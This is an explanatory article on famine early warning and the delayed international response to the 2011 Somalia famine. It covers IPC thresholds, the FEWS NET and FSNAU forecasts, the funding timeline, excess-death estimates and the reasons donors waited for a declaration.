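# Famine early warning and the delayed response to the 2011 Somalia famine

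## What is a famine, and how can it be forecast?

Famine early warning forecasts severe hunger months ahead, so that governments and aid agencies can act before people starve. Analysts use rainfall forecasts, harvest estimates, market prices and household surveys, and they publish their conclusions on a common scale of severity. In Somalia, two monitoring bodies began warning of a food crisis in August 2010. The United Nations declared famine in parts of the south on 20 July 2011, and around 250,000 people died, according to Reuters' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026).

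One of the two bodies was the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a network created in 1985 that the US government funds and administers. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2024) named the US Agency for International Development (USAID) as the network's funder. The network shut in January 2025 and was partly back online by September, according to *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* (Bharadwaj, King and Budimir, 2025). In May 2026 it was again publishing findings on Somalia, and its website disclaimer now names the State Department.

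The other was the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit for Somalia (FSNAU), which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) manages. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues on FSNAU's nutrition team, traces it to a food security unit founded in 1994, after the famine of 1992–93. The unit took on nutrition work and its present name in 2000. In 2008 FAO listed the European Commission and USAID as FSNAU's funders, so the US government helped fund both monitors.

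### The scale and its thresholds

Both bodies grade hunger on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). The name refers to both a five-phase scale and the partnership of agencies that maintains it. The scale began in Somalia in 2004, and analysts now use it in more than 30 countries. The table describes the phases in plain words, with death rates from the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) and malnutrition ranges from USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022).

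| Phase | Condition of a household | Children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets its needs without unusual measures | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Eats just enough, but struggles to pay for other essentials | 5–10% | under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids it by using up assets it lives from | 10–15% | 0.5–0.99 |
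| 4 Emergency | Has large food gaps, or narrows them by emergency measures such as eating seed or selling land | 15–30% | 1–1.99 |
| 5 Catastrophe / Famine | Has an extreme lack of food after exhausting every way of coping | 30% or more | 2 or more |

Phase 5 has two names because the IPC grades both households and areas. It is called Catastrophe for a household and Famine for an area. Under the 20% rule, which FEWS NET sets out in *What is the IPC?*, an area is assigned the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. If 12% of a district's people are in Phase 5 and another 10% are in Phase 4, the map shows the district as Phase 4 and does not show that 12% of its people are starving.

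Famine needs more than the 20% rule. Three conditions must hold together in the same area:

- At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, meaning that their weight for their height is more than two standard deviations below the reference median, or that they have the fluid swelling called oedema.
- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from disease acting together with malnutrition. Analysts leave out deaths from violence and other injuries.

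When there is clear evidence for only two of the three thresholds, analysts may still classify an area as "Famine with reasonable evidence" if they judge that it has probably passed the third. Governments and international agencies, rather than the IPC itself, formally declare famines based on the IPC's analysis, according to its famine fact sheet (IPC, 2024).

The famine threshold for deaths is 2 per 10,000 people per day, or 200 a day in a population of one million. FSNAU's median rate for southern Somalia was 0.7, which is already in the Phase 3 band and equals 70 deaths a day in a population of that size. At the famine threshold, such a population has 130 more deaths a day than usual, or 11,700 more over 90 days. The worst-hit places in 2011 were far above the threshold. In July, surveyors found a rate of 6.12 among the riverine farmers of Lower Shabelle. At that rate, more than 5% of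 the population would die in 90 days.

Conditions just below the famine threshold are nearly the same as conditions at it. An area with 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day loses 190 people per million daily and is classified as an Emergency, while an area with a rate of 2.0 loses 200 and can qualify as a Famine. Waiting for a Famine classification before responding therefore means accepting a death rate almost as high as that of a famine.

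### From failed rain to death

Life in rural southern Somalia follows two rainy seasons, the Gu (April to June) and the Deyr (October to December), with hot, dry months between them. Herders depend on the rains for pasture and water. Agropastoralists, who keep some animals but rely more on crops, need the rains for the harvest, as do farmers along the rivers. Townspeople buy their milk, grain and vegetables from these groups, so a bad season affects them too.

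A failed rainy season first reduces pasture, drinking water and crops, so the next harvest is small or absent. Farmers with less to weed or reap hire fewer labourers, and the wages that poor households live on fall. These households also have to buy grain that they would normally have grown, which pushes up its price. Many herders sell weak animals at the same time, so livestock prices fall. Economists track these changes through the terms of trade, which measure how much sorghum a day's wage or a goat will buy.

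Families respond by eating less and selling what they own, and some leave. In 2010–11 camel herders moved to better pasture and suffered less than the cattle-keeping agropastoralists and the riverine farmers. Children who have eaten too little for weeks become thin and are more likely to die if they catch cholera or measles. The IPC manual describes the same order, in which diet and health worsen first, then acute malnutrition rises, then mortality.

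The order in which a famine develops determines which measurements are useful for warning. Seasonal rainfall forecasts come earliest and are the least certain. Satellite measurements of rainfall follow during the season, then harvest estimates, livestock deaths, prices and wages. Surveys of what households eat and sell come later, closer to the harm. Malnutrition and death rates lag behind everything else, since a child's weight in July, for example, is the result of meals missed in May and June.

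Death surveys add a further delay because interviewers ask each household who has died over a recall period, often 90 days, and analysts average the death rate over that whole period. Suppose the rate is at its usual level of 0.7 deaths per 10,000 people per day for 60 days, then 3.0 for the last 30. The survey average is about 1.5, which is below the famine threshold of 2, even though the rate on the day of the interview is one and a half times the threshold.

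FEWS NET's *Famine in Somalia*, the analysis behind the 2011 declaration, fits this sequence. In July 2011, some seven months after the Deyr rains failed, surveyors covered 16 locations in the south. Child malnutrition was above 30% in 11 of them, but the death rate was above 2 in only five. The lag between malnutrition and deaths probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since child malnutrition in the south had been worrying since 2007 and some areas started closer to the 30% threshold. A donor who looked only at deaths would still have seen famine in fewer than half of the places where malnutrition was above 30%.

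The IPC classifies Phases 1 to 4 mainly by what people eat and how they get by, using malnutrition and mortality only as supporting evidence. A current Famine classification also requires evidence on malnutrition and mortality, so the label with the most power to move the public depends on the two slowest indicators. The IPC acknowledges in its fact sheet that action after a declaration is late, since many people will have died by then. War makes the delay worse. *Food Crisis Risk Monitoring*, by Vos, Husain and colleagues, points out that most of today's famine-like crises come from conflict, which usually obstructs the surveys a declaration requires.

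### How an analyst builds a projection

To avoid the lag, analysts use the early indicators to project future hunger. Every four months, FEWS NET's analysts estimate hunger for the next eight months. *How We Make Projections* lists the eight steps they follow. They set the area and period, classify the current situation, and write down assumptions about the months ahead. They then estimate how the assumed conditions would affect poor households' income and their food, classify the households, and classify the area. Finally, they name events that could change the result.

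The first assumption is usually about rainfall. FEWS NET's food security analysts are mostly social scientists, and scientists train them to read seasonal forecasts, satellite images and climate patterns such as El Niño and La Niña, according to Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*. The analysts draft a rainfall assumption and the scientists review it every month. In 2010, La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific, brought unusually poor Deyr rains to Somalia.

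The analyst works out how rain will affect crops, then demand for labour, and then prices. This requires separate assumptions about prices and about how everyone involved will behave. FEWS NET's *Developing Price Projections for Food Security Early Warning* (2018) includes the likely responses of various actors in its method. To estimate hunger, the analyst then takes a profile of how poor households feed themselves in a normal year and applies the expected changes to each source of food.

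FSNAU's figures for the agropastoral zone of Bakool, a region in the south, show how this works. They date from August 2011, when the crisis was already under way, but an analyst working months earlier would do the same calculation with forecast values. Poor households made up 40% of the zone. In the baseline year, they got a quarter of their minimum food basket from each of four sources.

| Source of food | Share in baseline year | Change by 2010–11 | Share left |
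|---|---|---|---|
| Own crops | 25% | harvest down 88% | 3% |
| Food bought with wages | 25% | sorghum per day's wage down 57% | 11% |
| Food bought by selling livestock | 25% | sorghum per goat down 76% | 6% |
| Other | 25% | some decline likely | 25% at most |

The last column is simple multiplication and assumes that people work as many days and sell as many animals as before. It adds up to about 45% of the food a household needs to survive. If the "other" sources also shrank by a fifth, the total would be 40%. Both totals fall within the 40–50% that Nur and colleagues say poor households in the zone could still obtain.

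The failed harvest removed 22 percentage points of the food basket, while the collapse in how much food people could buy with wages and money from selling goats removed 33. An analyst who forecast the rain and the harvest perfectly but ignored prices would have missed more than half of the shortfall.

The analyst also has to assess whether households could make up the difference. To buy the usual amount of sorghum, a Bakool family would have had to sell about four times as many goats, or find more than twice as many days of work in a year when work was scarce. Selling goats at that rate would eventually leave the family with none, and if neighbours did the same, goat prices would fall further.

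The analyst then adds humanitarian aid. Under current IPC rules, a projection counts only aid that agencies have planned and that is likely to be both funded and delivered, so an unanswered appeal does not count. The forecast therefore includes a guess about what donors, its main readers, will do. If the analyst assumes that food deliveries will cover a quarter of the needs of those Bakool households, their 45% rises to 70% and the projected phase may improve. If the food does not arrive, the projection will have been too optimistic. FEWS NET partly addresses this by publishing a second set of maps, with an exclamation mark on every area that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. In southern Somalia an analyst had little aid to add, because local militias had forced international organisations out in 2009.

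The last step is to classify the zone. Poor households in Bakool had less than half the food they needed and made up 40% of the zone, twice the 20% that the first famine threshold requires. The analyst has to infer malnutrition and deaths by judging how long such a gap can last before children become acutely malnourished and people die.

### Classification, projection and risk of famine

A current classification describes present conditions, while a projection is a forecast of the most likely conditions in a stated period, given stated assumptions. Either can place an area in Famine, and when a Famine is projected, the present figures may still be below the thresholds. The rules therefore allow analysts to call a famine before the deaths occur if they think it is the most likely outcome.

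Analysts often see a real danger of famine without thinking it the most likely scenario. For these cases the IPC has a separate finding, "risk of famine", which its *Risk of Famine* defines as a reasonable probability of famine in the projection period. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) describes five grades of likelihood for famine scenarios, from very low to very high. At "low", FEWS NET makes no announcement. At "moderate", it announces a risk of famine, and at "high", famine has become the most likely scenario and analysts classify it that way. The grades have no percentages attached, so a minister reading "moderate" cannot tell whether it means one chance in ten or one in three, and those might call for quite different sums of money.

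A risk finding is also easy to overlook, because IPC maps and population figures show only the most likely scenario. The risk is described in the text, without an estimate of how many people it threatens. The terms were different at the time of the 2010–11 warnings, when the 2008 edition of the IPC manual graded the risk of a worsening phase as "watch", "moderate risk" or "high risk".

Burhakaba, a district of about 200,000 people in Somalia's Bay region, received the modern label in May 2026. Reuters reported that more than 37% of its young children were acutely malnourished, which is above the famine threshold for that indicator. FEWS NET thought the rains in the south would most likely improve enough to stabilize conditions for a while. Both FEWS NET and the IPC also considered a worse case plausible, in which the Gu rains would fail. The IPC's version also included soaring food prices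 and less aid than expected. The IPC had projected that 5.5 million Somalis would be in Phase 3 or worse during the same months, but the number had already reached about 6 million because less rain had fallen than its analysts had assumed.

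## What was forecast in 2010 and 2011, what was done, and when did people die?

The warnings began in August 2010, when conditions in Somalia were improving. The Gu rains that year were exceptionally good across most of the country's farmland, herds recovered, and inflation eased in the towns, so fewer people needed help. FSNAU cautioned that month that the next rainy season looked poor and could easily reverse these gains, according to a chronology that Nur and colleagues compiled after the famine. FEWS NET also issued an alert about La Niña in August. It thought the harvest due in February 2011 could fall well short in Somalia, south-eastern Kenya and northern Tanzania, depending on how severe La Niña became. It also expected herders in the Horn of Africa to have less pasture and water from October to March.

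The forecasts became firmer over the autumn. On 28 September, FEWS NET judged that La Niña would probably last into early 2011. On 2 November, it advised that early support for people's livelihoods could soften the effects. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) gives one example of such support, which is buying animals from herders before the animals weaken, so that families get a better price and can spend the money on the rest of the herd.

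The Deyr rains then failed, and parts of Somalia, Kenya and Ethiopia got less than 30% of their average rain between October and December, according to Food Security Portal's *FEWS NET Releases Food Security Alert for East Africa*. On 16 December, FSNAU expected a severe, large-scale crisis to persist in most of southern Somalia, given the restrictions on aid there. In the same month, a regional working group on food security told donors, UN agencies and charities to prepare "now at country level", according to *A Dangerous Delay*, a briefing for Oxfam and Save the Children (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012).

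On 26 January 2011, FSNAU reported crop failure and a severe water shortage. Its seasonal assessment put the number of Somalis in crisis at 2.4 million, a fifth more than after the Gu season. In the south the number rose by 64%, to 855,000, not counting people who had already fled their homes. FSNAU was most worried about areas that had been in crisis for three years, including Hiran and Bakool. In its *Drought Alerts*, it also named Gedo and Juba as areas of emerging crisis.

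### What the March alert claimed

FEWS NET first raised the possibility of famine on 15 March 2011, in its *East Africa Food Security Alert* (2011). Several agencies had met in February and March to develop rainfall scenarios. In the most likely scenario, the eastern Horn would get 60–80% of its average rainfall between March and May. The rain would also be poorly distributed over the season, further reducing its benefit to crops and pasture. Hunger would worsen through September, and more people would need emergency aid to stay alive.

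In the worst case, less than half the average rain would fall, crops would fail over a wide area, and livestock would die in huge numbers. FEWS NET wrote that "localized famine conditions" would then be possible in the marginal cropping areas of Juba and Hiran, where agencies had little access and median child malnutrition had already passed 25% in December.

Famine therefore depended on a rainy season that had barely begun, and forecasters were unsure how it would go. *Somalia Drought Watch, March 2011* (2011) reports that climate models pointed to "near to below normal" rainfall in Somalia, a much milder forecast than one of less than half the usual rain.

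FEWS NET nevertheless called current aid inadequate and asked for large-scale emergency assistance for existing hunger. It expected food security to remain critical until at least May or June even if the rains were average, because the previous harvest had failed and prices were still rising. In the town of Baidoa, red sorghum cost 130% more than a year earlier. FEWS NET also asked agencies to start planning for the major crisis that would follow if the rains failed. Even a donor who thought famine unlikely had good reason to fund the emergency assistance.

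On 21 March, FEWS NET and FSNAU issued a joint alert warning that extreme food insecurity was likely in Somalia. They listed the lack of a humanitarian response among the causes, alongside drought.

### April to July

The Gu rains started late. FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Outlook April to September 2011* (2011) still treated rainfall of about 80% of average as most likely, but described the worst case, as little as 50%, as "increasingly likely" as the season went on. Hunger was already worse than FEWS NET had expected in January. Because so little aid was getting in, rural families depended more than usual on their own crops and animals, and therefore on the rain.

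FSNAU's April publications described a country with few reserves. Its *Food Security and Nutrition Quarterly Brief* (2011) reported that the dry season from January to March had been particularly harsh and that the Shabelle river had dropped. FSNAU's nutrition analysts graded the south "Very Critical", the second-worst grade on their scale. The UN estimated that the drought had already displaced some 50,000 people.

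FEWS NET's *East Africa Food Security Alert* (2011) of 6 May called the rains so far "extremely poor" in both Kenya and Somalia. It said that conditions in Kenya, particularly in pastoral areas, were moving towards the worst case FEWS NET had described in March. For Somalia, where some rain had fallen in the last week of April, it reported that hunger remained at Crisis and Emergency levels. It advised agencies to activate their response plans.

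Another regional alert followed on 7 June. Nur and colleagues summarize it in nearly the same words that opened FEWS NET's March alert, so their summary may not show how much the message had changed. On 20 June, FSNAU warned that the crisis would deepen in the second half of the year, after two poor rainy seasons in a row and with food prices at a record high.

From June, at least 1,300 Somalis a day were arriving at the Dadaab refugee camps in Kenya. Between 30% and 40% of new arrivals in the Kenyan and Ethiopian camps were acutely malnourished. More Somali children had died in the feeding centres of Kenya's camps in the first three months of 2011 than in all of 2010. Evidence of deaths was therefore available by the spring, but it came from refugee camps across the border rather than surveys inside Somalia.

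### Was the famine predicted months ahead?

Some later accounts overstate what FEWS NET forecast in 2010. AFRICOM's *Famine Soon to Worsen in Somalia, Report Predicts* (2011) says FEWS NET predicted the onset of famine "as much as a year ago", and *Somalia's Famine-Affected Area Expands* says it predicted the likelihood of famine more than a year before September 2011. In August 2010, FEWS NET was actually forecasting dry weather and a poor harvest. Its own account, *When early warning is not enough*, refers to 11 months of early warning, with a "specific Famine warning" in March 2011. The lead time therefore depends on whether it is counted from the forecast of a poor harvest or from the warning of famine.

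| Forecast | First issued | Time before the declaration of 20 July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor rains and a possible harvest shortfall | August 2010 | 11 months |
| Severe crisis persisting in most of the south | 16 December 2010 | 7 months |
| Localized famine possible if less than half the usual rain fell | 15 March 2011 | 4 months |
| Worst-case rains increasingly likely | April 2011 | about 3 months |
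| Famine as the most likely outcome | no alert in Nur and colleagues' chronology | none |

Famine went from a worst case to the expected outcome sometime between April and July, as the rains failed, but no alert in the chronology marks the change. Bailey comes closest to dating it in a chart of selected warnings, where he paraphrases the last one before the declaration as "Worst-case scenario is being realized". A donor who had promised to pay as soon as analysts called famine the most likely outcome would have had at most a few weeks' notice.

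The March alert was also inaccurate about the location. The later famine declarations covered parts of Bakool, Bay, and Lower and Middle Shabelle, along with displaced people in and around Mogadishu, but never Juba or Hiran. In August, analysts described 50,000 people outside the declared areas as facing famine-level food deficits, and some of them lived in Juba. Still, Juba and Hiran together account for only about a tenth of the excess deaths in the best available estimate, while Lower Shabelle and Mogadishu account for three-fifths. Some people from Juba and Hiran may have fled and died elsewhere, which would make the forecast look worse than it was.

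In August, the forecasters may have erred in the opposite direction, by being too pessimistic. According to AFRICOM, FEWS NET expected on 24 August that famine would cover most of southern Somalia within four to six weeks. Famine reached Bay, but in October surveyors still found death rates of 0.9 to 1.6 per 10,000 people per day among Juba's farmers and herders, below the famine threshold of 2. Money had started to arrive by then, so the forecast may instead have helped to prevent the wider famine it predicted.

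This difficulty affects any scoring of famine forecasts. *Five levels of famine prevention* cites Backer and Billing's review of FEWS NET's forecasts in 25 countries, and gives an accuracy of 84% for forecasts of Phase 3 or worse but only 29% for forecasts of famine. The paper suggests that aid prompted by the warning may explain part of the gap.

The forecasters predicted a severe food crisis well in advance, and they were right about its cause. Four months ahead, they warned that famine was possible under a condition that was later met, but they did not predict outright that it would happen.

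### How many warnings were there?

Bailey counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from FEWS NET and FSNAU between August 2010 and the declaration of famine. Nur and colleagues' chronology has only 12 dated entries for the same period, but several entries cover more than one publication. The total is 16 if each publication is counted separately and a nutrition update of 8 July, which Nur and colleagues mention in passing, is included.

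The counts differ because they include different things. The 78 bulletins average about seven a month, far more than the number of formal alerts, so they must include routine publications. From late March, for example, FEWS NET planned to publish one rainfall update for Somalia and another for the region every ten days. Nur and colleagues counted only the publications they considered warnings. Bailey took his figures from a January 2012 presentation by Chris Hillbruner of FEWS NET and Grainne Moloney of FSNAU, who had counted their own organizations' warnings.

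The larger number shows that nobody following Somalia could have missed the crisis. But it is a poor measure of how strong the warnings were, because an April rainfall update and the 15 March famine scenario each count as one bulletin. An official who received seven documents a month would also have had to work out which ones called for a decision.

### The July surveys and the declaration

FSNAU's next main round of nutrition and mortality surveys took place in July, and this timing helped determine when anyone could declare a famine. In the months before May 2011, surveys covered very little of the south. *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013), the main study of the death toll, recommends moving the year's first round from June–July to February–April and adding surveys when conditions seem to be worsening.

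FSNAU ran 18 surveys across the south in July and managed them remotely because its staff could not move freely. Specialists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention checked the data. Checchi and Robinson later re-analysed the surveys. Their figures for some of the groups are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group surveyed in July 2011 | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Deaths per 10,000 children under five per day | Famine declared |
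|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Shabelle, riverine farmers | 6.08 (4.64–7.99) | 16.38 | 20 July |
| Mogadishu, displaced people | 4.37 (3.42–5.59) | 12.21 | 3 August |
| Afgooye, displaced people | 4.33 (3.38–5.54) | 10.72 | 3 August |
| Lower Shabelle, agropastoralists | 4.29 (3.16–5.82) | 9.39 | 20 July |
| Middle Shabelle, agropastoralists | 2.31 (1.81–2.94) | 5.04 | 3 August, in two districts |
| Hiran, agropastoralists | 1.54 (1.21–1.95) | 3.07 | never |
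| Juba, riverine farmers | 1.15 (0.87–1.51) | 3.43 | never |
| Bay, agropastoralists | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 2.93 | 5 September |

These rates are averages over the previous three months, so the 6.08 recorded among Lower Shabelle's riverine farmers means that their death rate almost certainly passed the famine threshold well before July. The famine there was probably weeks old when the UN declared it on 20 July, along with famine in the agropastoral areas of Bakool.

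In Bay, the change came later. Its death rate roughly doubled between surveys, from 1.10 deaths per 10,000 people per day in July to 2.17 in August, even though the two three-month survey periods overlap by about 60 days. If both surveys were accurate, the daily rate in the last 30 days of the August period was about 3.2 per 10,000 higher than in the first 30 days of the July period. Sampling error makes that figure rough, but deaths in Bay were clearly rising very fast while its average death rate was still below the famine threshold. Child malnutrition there reached 58%, nearly twice the famine threshold for malnutrition.

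By 5 September 2011, when the UN added the Bay region to the famine areas, FSNAU and FEWS NET counted 4 million Somalis in crisis, 3 million of them in the south. About 750,000 people faced famine conditions.

### What happened to the money

The UN raised money for Somalia through a consolidated appeal, which combined aid agencies' plans and costs for the year into one request to donors. Bailey compared funding for the 2011 appeal with the warnings, using the UN's tracking data. Cumulative funding stayed almost flat until July, even as the alerts became more urgent, and was lower than in recent years. It stood at $309 million on 20 July, the day of the famine declaration, and $625 million by 20 August.

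Donors gave $316 million in the month after the famine declaration, more than in the previous seven months. This was about $10 million a day, compared with an average of about $1.5 million a day from the start of the year until the declaration. Donors learned little from the declaration about the causes or direction of the crisis that the alerts had not already covered, but it added confirmed death rates and the word "famine". The next section examines why donors waited for these.

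The agencies, like the donors, failed to react. They kept their funding request flat through the spring and raised it only after the famine declaration. A donor who agreed in April to fund the whole request would still have been funding a plan that did not reflect the March alert. According to Hillier and Dempsey, most agencies in southern and central Somalia had started some kind of response after the Deyr rains failed, but they expanded it substantially only after July.

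The appeal leaves out some of the aid, including the money that Somalis abroad sent to their relatives and aid elsewhere in the region. By early August, the US had provided $459 million to the Horn of Africa since the previous October and had delivered 360,000 tonnes of food, much of which it had stored in the region in advance, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). The US had acted on the warnings in the region but severely limited its aid to Somalia because of sanctions rules, which a later section covers.

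Treatment expanded much more slowly than funding. Nur and colleagues report that outpatient programmes in Somalia treated 7,500 severely malnourished children a month early in 2011 and 9,000 in August. About 190,000 Somali children were severely malnourished at the time, so reaching them all at the August rate would have taken 21 months. Programmes for moderately malnourished children grew from 18,000 a month to 25,000. August was only the first full month after the famine declaration, and agencies needed time to hire staff, ship supplies and negotiate access. If the money had arrived in March, agencies would have faced the same delays, but before deaths peaked.

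The next Deyr rains were above average, and the harvest that followed brought food prices down. On 3 February 2012, within seven months of the famine declaration, the UN announced that famine conditions had ended, though nearly a third of the population remained in crisis.

It is hard to tell how much the new money contributed to the fall in deaths. Checchi and Robinson estimate that the death rate across southern and central Somalia peaked around June and July, before most of the money could have had any effect. They give three likely reasons for the decline that followed: epidemics of measles and cholera subsided, the good harvest made food affordable, and aid reached more places, including Mogadishu. These changes happened at around the same time, and their data cannot separate the effects.

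### The same drought in Kenya and Ethiopia

Somalia can be roughly compared with Kenya and Ethiopia. Hillier and Dempsey judge that the failed rains of late 2010 and the poor rains of early 2011 hit the drylands of all three countries almost equally, but famine was declared only in Somalia.

Ethiopia could expand an existing system, the Productive Safety Net Programme, which supports poor households every year. In the drought, the programme used its contingency budget of 20%. A group of charities extended its food programme to more than 300,000 additional people, and early in 2011 the government drew up a plan for farming and livestock. But official figures lagged behind events. The government raised its estimate of the number of people needing aid from 2.8 million in February to 4.5 million by July, and donors suspected the true number was higher still.

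Kenya responded more slowly. It did food assessments only twice a year, and the numbers were months out of date when the reports appeared. The government declared an emergency on 30 May, 11 weeks after the March alert, and took another three months to set up coordination. A cash programme for hungry households was still a pilot, and attempts at rapid expansion failed.

Both countries therefore also responded late to accurate warnings, but without the death toll of southern Somalia, which shows that a late response to a drought does not always end in famine. Earlier aid explains at most part of the difference. Southern Somalia was at war, had no effective government, and had lost most of its aid agencies before the drought began, and the people waiting for aid there had far less to fall back on.

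### How many people died?

Nobody had a reliable death toll during the famine, and the UN published no running estimate. In January 2012, Hillier and Dempsey cited a figure of 50,000–100,000 deaths. FSNAU and FEWS NET then commissioned Checchi, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and Robinson, of Johns Hopkins University, to estimate the death toll. Their estimate, published in May 2013, was far higher than the earlier figure.

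Somalia has no working system for registering deaths, so they had to calculate the toll from death rates:

excess deaths = (actual death rate − expected death rate) × population × time

The riverine farmers of Lower Shabelle numbered about 200,000. Their death rate was 6.08 per 10,000 people per day, compared with an expected rate of about 0.7. The difference of 5.4 per 10,000 amounts to 108 excess deaths a day, or about 3,200 a month.

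Checchi and Robinson did this calculation for each month for 42 groups, defined by region and livelihood. Where a survey covered a group in a given month, they used the survey's death rate. For the other months, they estimated the rate with a statistical model built from 205 surveys carried out since 2007. The model predicts the death rate from location, livelihood, armed conflict, epidemics, the presence of food aid, and how much grain a day's wage would buy. When they tested the model on surveys not used to build it, its estimates were within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day of the surveyed rate 77% of the time. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs to see how much the total could vary.

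There were an estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About 133,000 of the dead were children under five. The emergency killed 4.6% of the population of southern and central Somalia, and in Lower Shabelle it killed 9% of all people and nearly 18% of young children. About 69,000 of the dead were displaced people.

The range of 244,000 to 273,000 makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It takes for granted one particular answer to the question of how many people would have died anyway, and Checchi and Robinson tried three:

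- The death rates in earlier surveys from times when a day's wage bought at least as much food as in mid-2006 give 164,000 excess deaths.
- The death rates in earlier surveys from areas in IPC Phases 1 and 2 give 196,000.
- The model's estimate of the death rate with food purchasing power at its pre-crisis level and no epidemics gives 258,000.

They preferred the last method because it sets a separate expected rate for each group and allows for the war and the absence of aid. It probably counts some deaths that the famine did not cause, since, as they acknowledge, Somalia would have had some measles and cholera anyway. Across all three methods, the possible range is 143,000 to 273,000 deaths, so the widely quoted figure of 258,000 is close to the top.

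The estimated death toll is also uncertain because it is proportional to the population, and Somalia had not held a census since 1975. Checchi and Robinson started from an estimate of 9.3 million people for the whole country in 2010, while the UN was still using a figure of 7.5 million from 2005. A population 10% smaller would mean 10% fewer deaths. The model also calculates deaths among young children separately from deaths at all ages, which produces some inconsistent results. In Bay, it gives 20,900 excess deaths among young children but only 20,700 among people of all ages, which could be true only if the crisis had slightly reduced deaths among everyone else. The gap is well within the two figures' margins of error.

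The toll could also be too low. It leaves out people who died later from the effects of malnutrition, people who fled elsewhere, and refugees in the Kenyan and Ethiopian camps, where there were probably thousands of excess deaths. Even the lowest figure, 143,000, is well above what Hillier and Dempsey cited in early 2012.

### How many died before the declaration?

Checchi and Robinson estimate that excess deaths began to rise in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011 until at least September. The overall death rate peaked at about 2.5 per 10,000 people per day, against an expected rate of 0.5 to 0.8. They graph the monthly deaths without listing the figures, but their percentages imply a population of about 5.6 million, which would put the peak at roughly 30,000 excess deaths a month.

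These numbers put the share of deaths that came before the famine declaration on 20 July between about 21% and 82%, a wide range. At 20,000 deaths a month, at least 53,000 people (about 21% of the total) died between 1 May and the declaration, and at least 47,000 (about 18%) died between the declaration and the end of September.

A narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the early months. If excess deaths rose in a straight line from zero at the start of October to 20,000 a month at the start of May, they would have totalled 70,000 by the end of April. Another 53,000 to 79,000 would have followed by 20 July, at 20,000 to 30,000 a month. The total before the declaration would be 123,000 to 149,000, or 48–58% of all excess deaths. If deaths rose slowly at first and then faster, the share would be lower, perhaps 40%. About half is a reasonable central estimate.

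The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how many of the deaths were still to come at each warning. On 15 March, when FEWS NET first described a possible famine, about 43,000 of the 258,000 had died, and five-sixths of the deaths were still to come. By 6 May, when FEWS NET advised agencies to activate their response plans, about 73,000 had died, and more than 70% of the deaths were still to come. By 20 July, about half of the 258,000 had died. Aid sent on any of these dates could not have saved everyone who died later, because it takes weeks or months to arrive and much of the south was hard to reach.

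The early part of this curve is the least certain because there were hardly any surveys before May 2011, so Checchi and Robinson's figures depend mainly on the model. The rise begins in December rather than October if either of the other two methods is used to estimate expected deaths. Better evidence for the early deaths would have required surveys in the spring, when forecasters were already asking for aid in their alerts.

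## Why did donors and agencies wait for proof?

Two studies by Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a London research institute, offer the fullest explanation of the delay. For the first, published in 2012, Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning bodies, and held a two-day workshop with experts. The second, *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013), adds another workshop and field research in East and West Africa. Many of the interviewees had reason to blame someone else for a notorious failure. Their accounts are good evidence of how insiders understood the delay, but weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed to it.

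### What an official stood to lose

Bailey's central argument is about officials in donor governments, who answer to taxpayers at home but not to hungry people in Somalia. An official deciding on early funding faces four possible outcomes.

| | Official funds early | Official waits |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis was coming | Fewer people suffer, but nobody can easily prove that the aid made the difference | People die, and many donors share the blame |
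| No crisis was coming | The money looks wasted, and the decision is easy to trace | Nothing happens |

When donors fund relief early and no famine follows, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the aid prevented one or none was coming. An official who prevented a famine would therefore struggle to show that one had been coming.

A made-up example shows how strongly this favours waiting. Suppose an official counts the blame for a false alarm as 10 points, the credit for preventing a crisis as 1, and the blame for responding late as 1. If *p* is the chance of a crisis, funding early is the better choice for the official only if

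*p* × (1 + 1) > (1 − *p*) × 10

This requires *p* to be above 83%. If the official expected as much blame for a late response as for a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 48%. The calculation leaves out the number of people who might die. Real officials care about deaths, so the example exaggerates, but Bailey similarly describes delay as a way for officials to manage risks to themselves, by asking for more information or passing the decision to someone else.

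The evidence that donor officials feared being punished for funding a false alarm is mostly second-hand. An agency employee, not a donor official, told Bailey that agencies were asking officials "to put their jobs on the line". The 2012 study gives no example of anyone being punished for this, though officials may still fear a punishment that rarely happens.

Bailey considers politics more important than these incentives, because ministers can overrule cautious officials. Donors responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000 but much faster to the one in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Ethiopia an important ally. In Somalia, counter-terrorism policy slowed the response, as a later section explains. But it cannot explain the whole delay, because donors were also late in 2011 in Ethiopia, where they worked closely with the government.

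### The declaration as a trigger

Most donors behaved as if they had to wait for a famine declaration, though no rule required it. One early-warning provider told Bailey that donors had cared only about total mortality. In February 2011, FEWS NET warned that poor rains from April to June could cause a severe crisis, but one donor called this warning "not useful to unlock resources". Officials wanted figures for malnutrition and deaths, which lag behind rainfall and prices by months.

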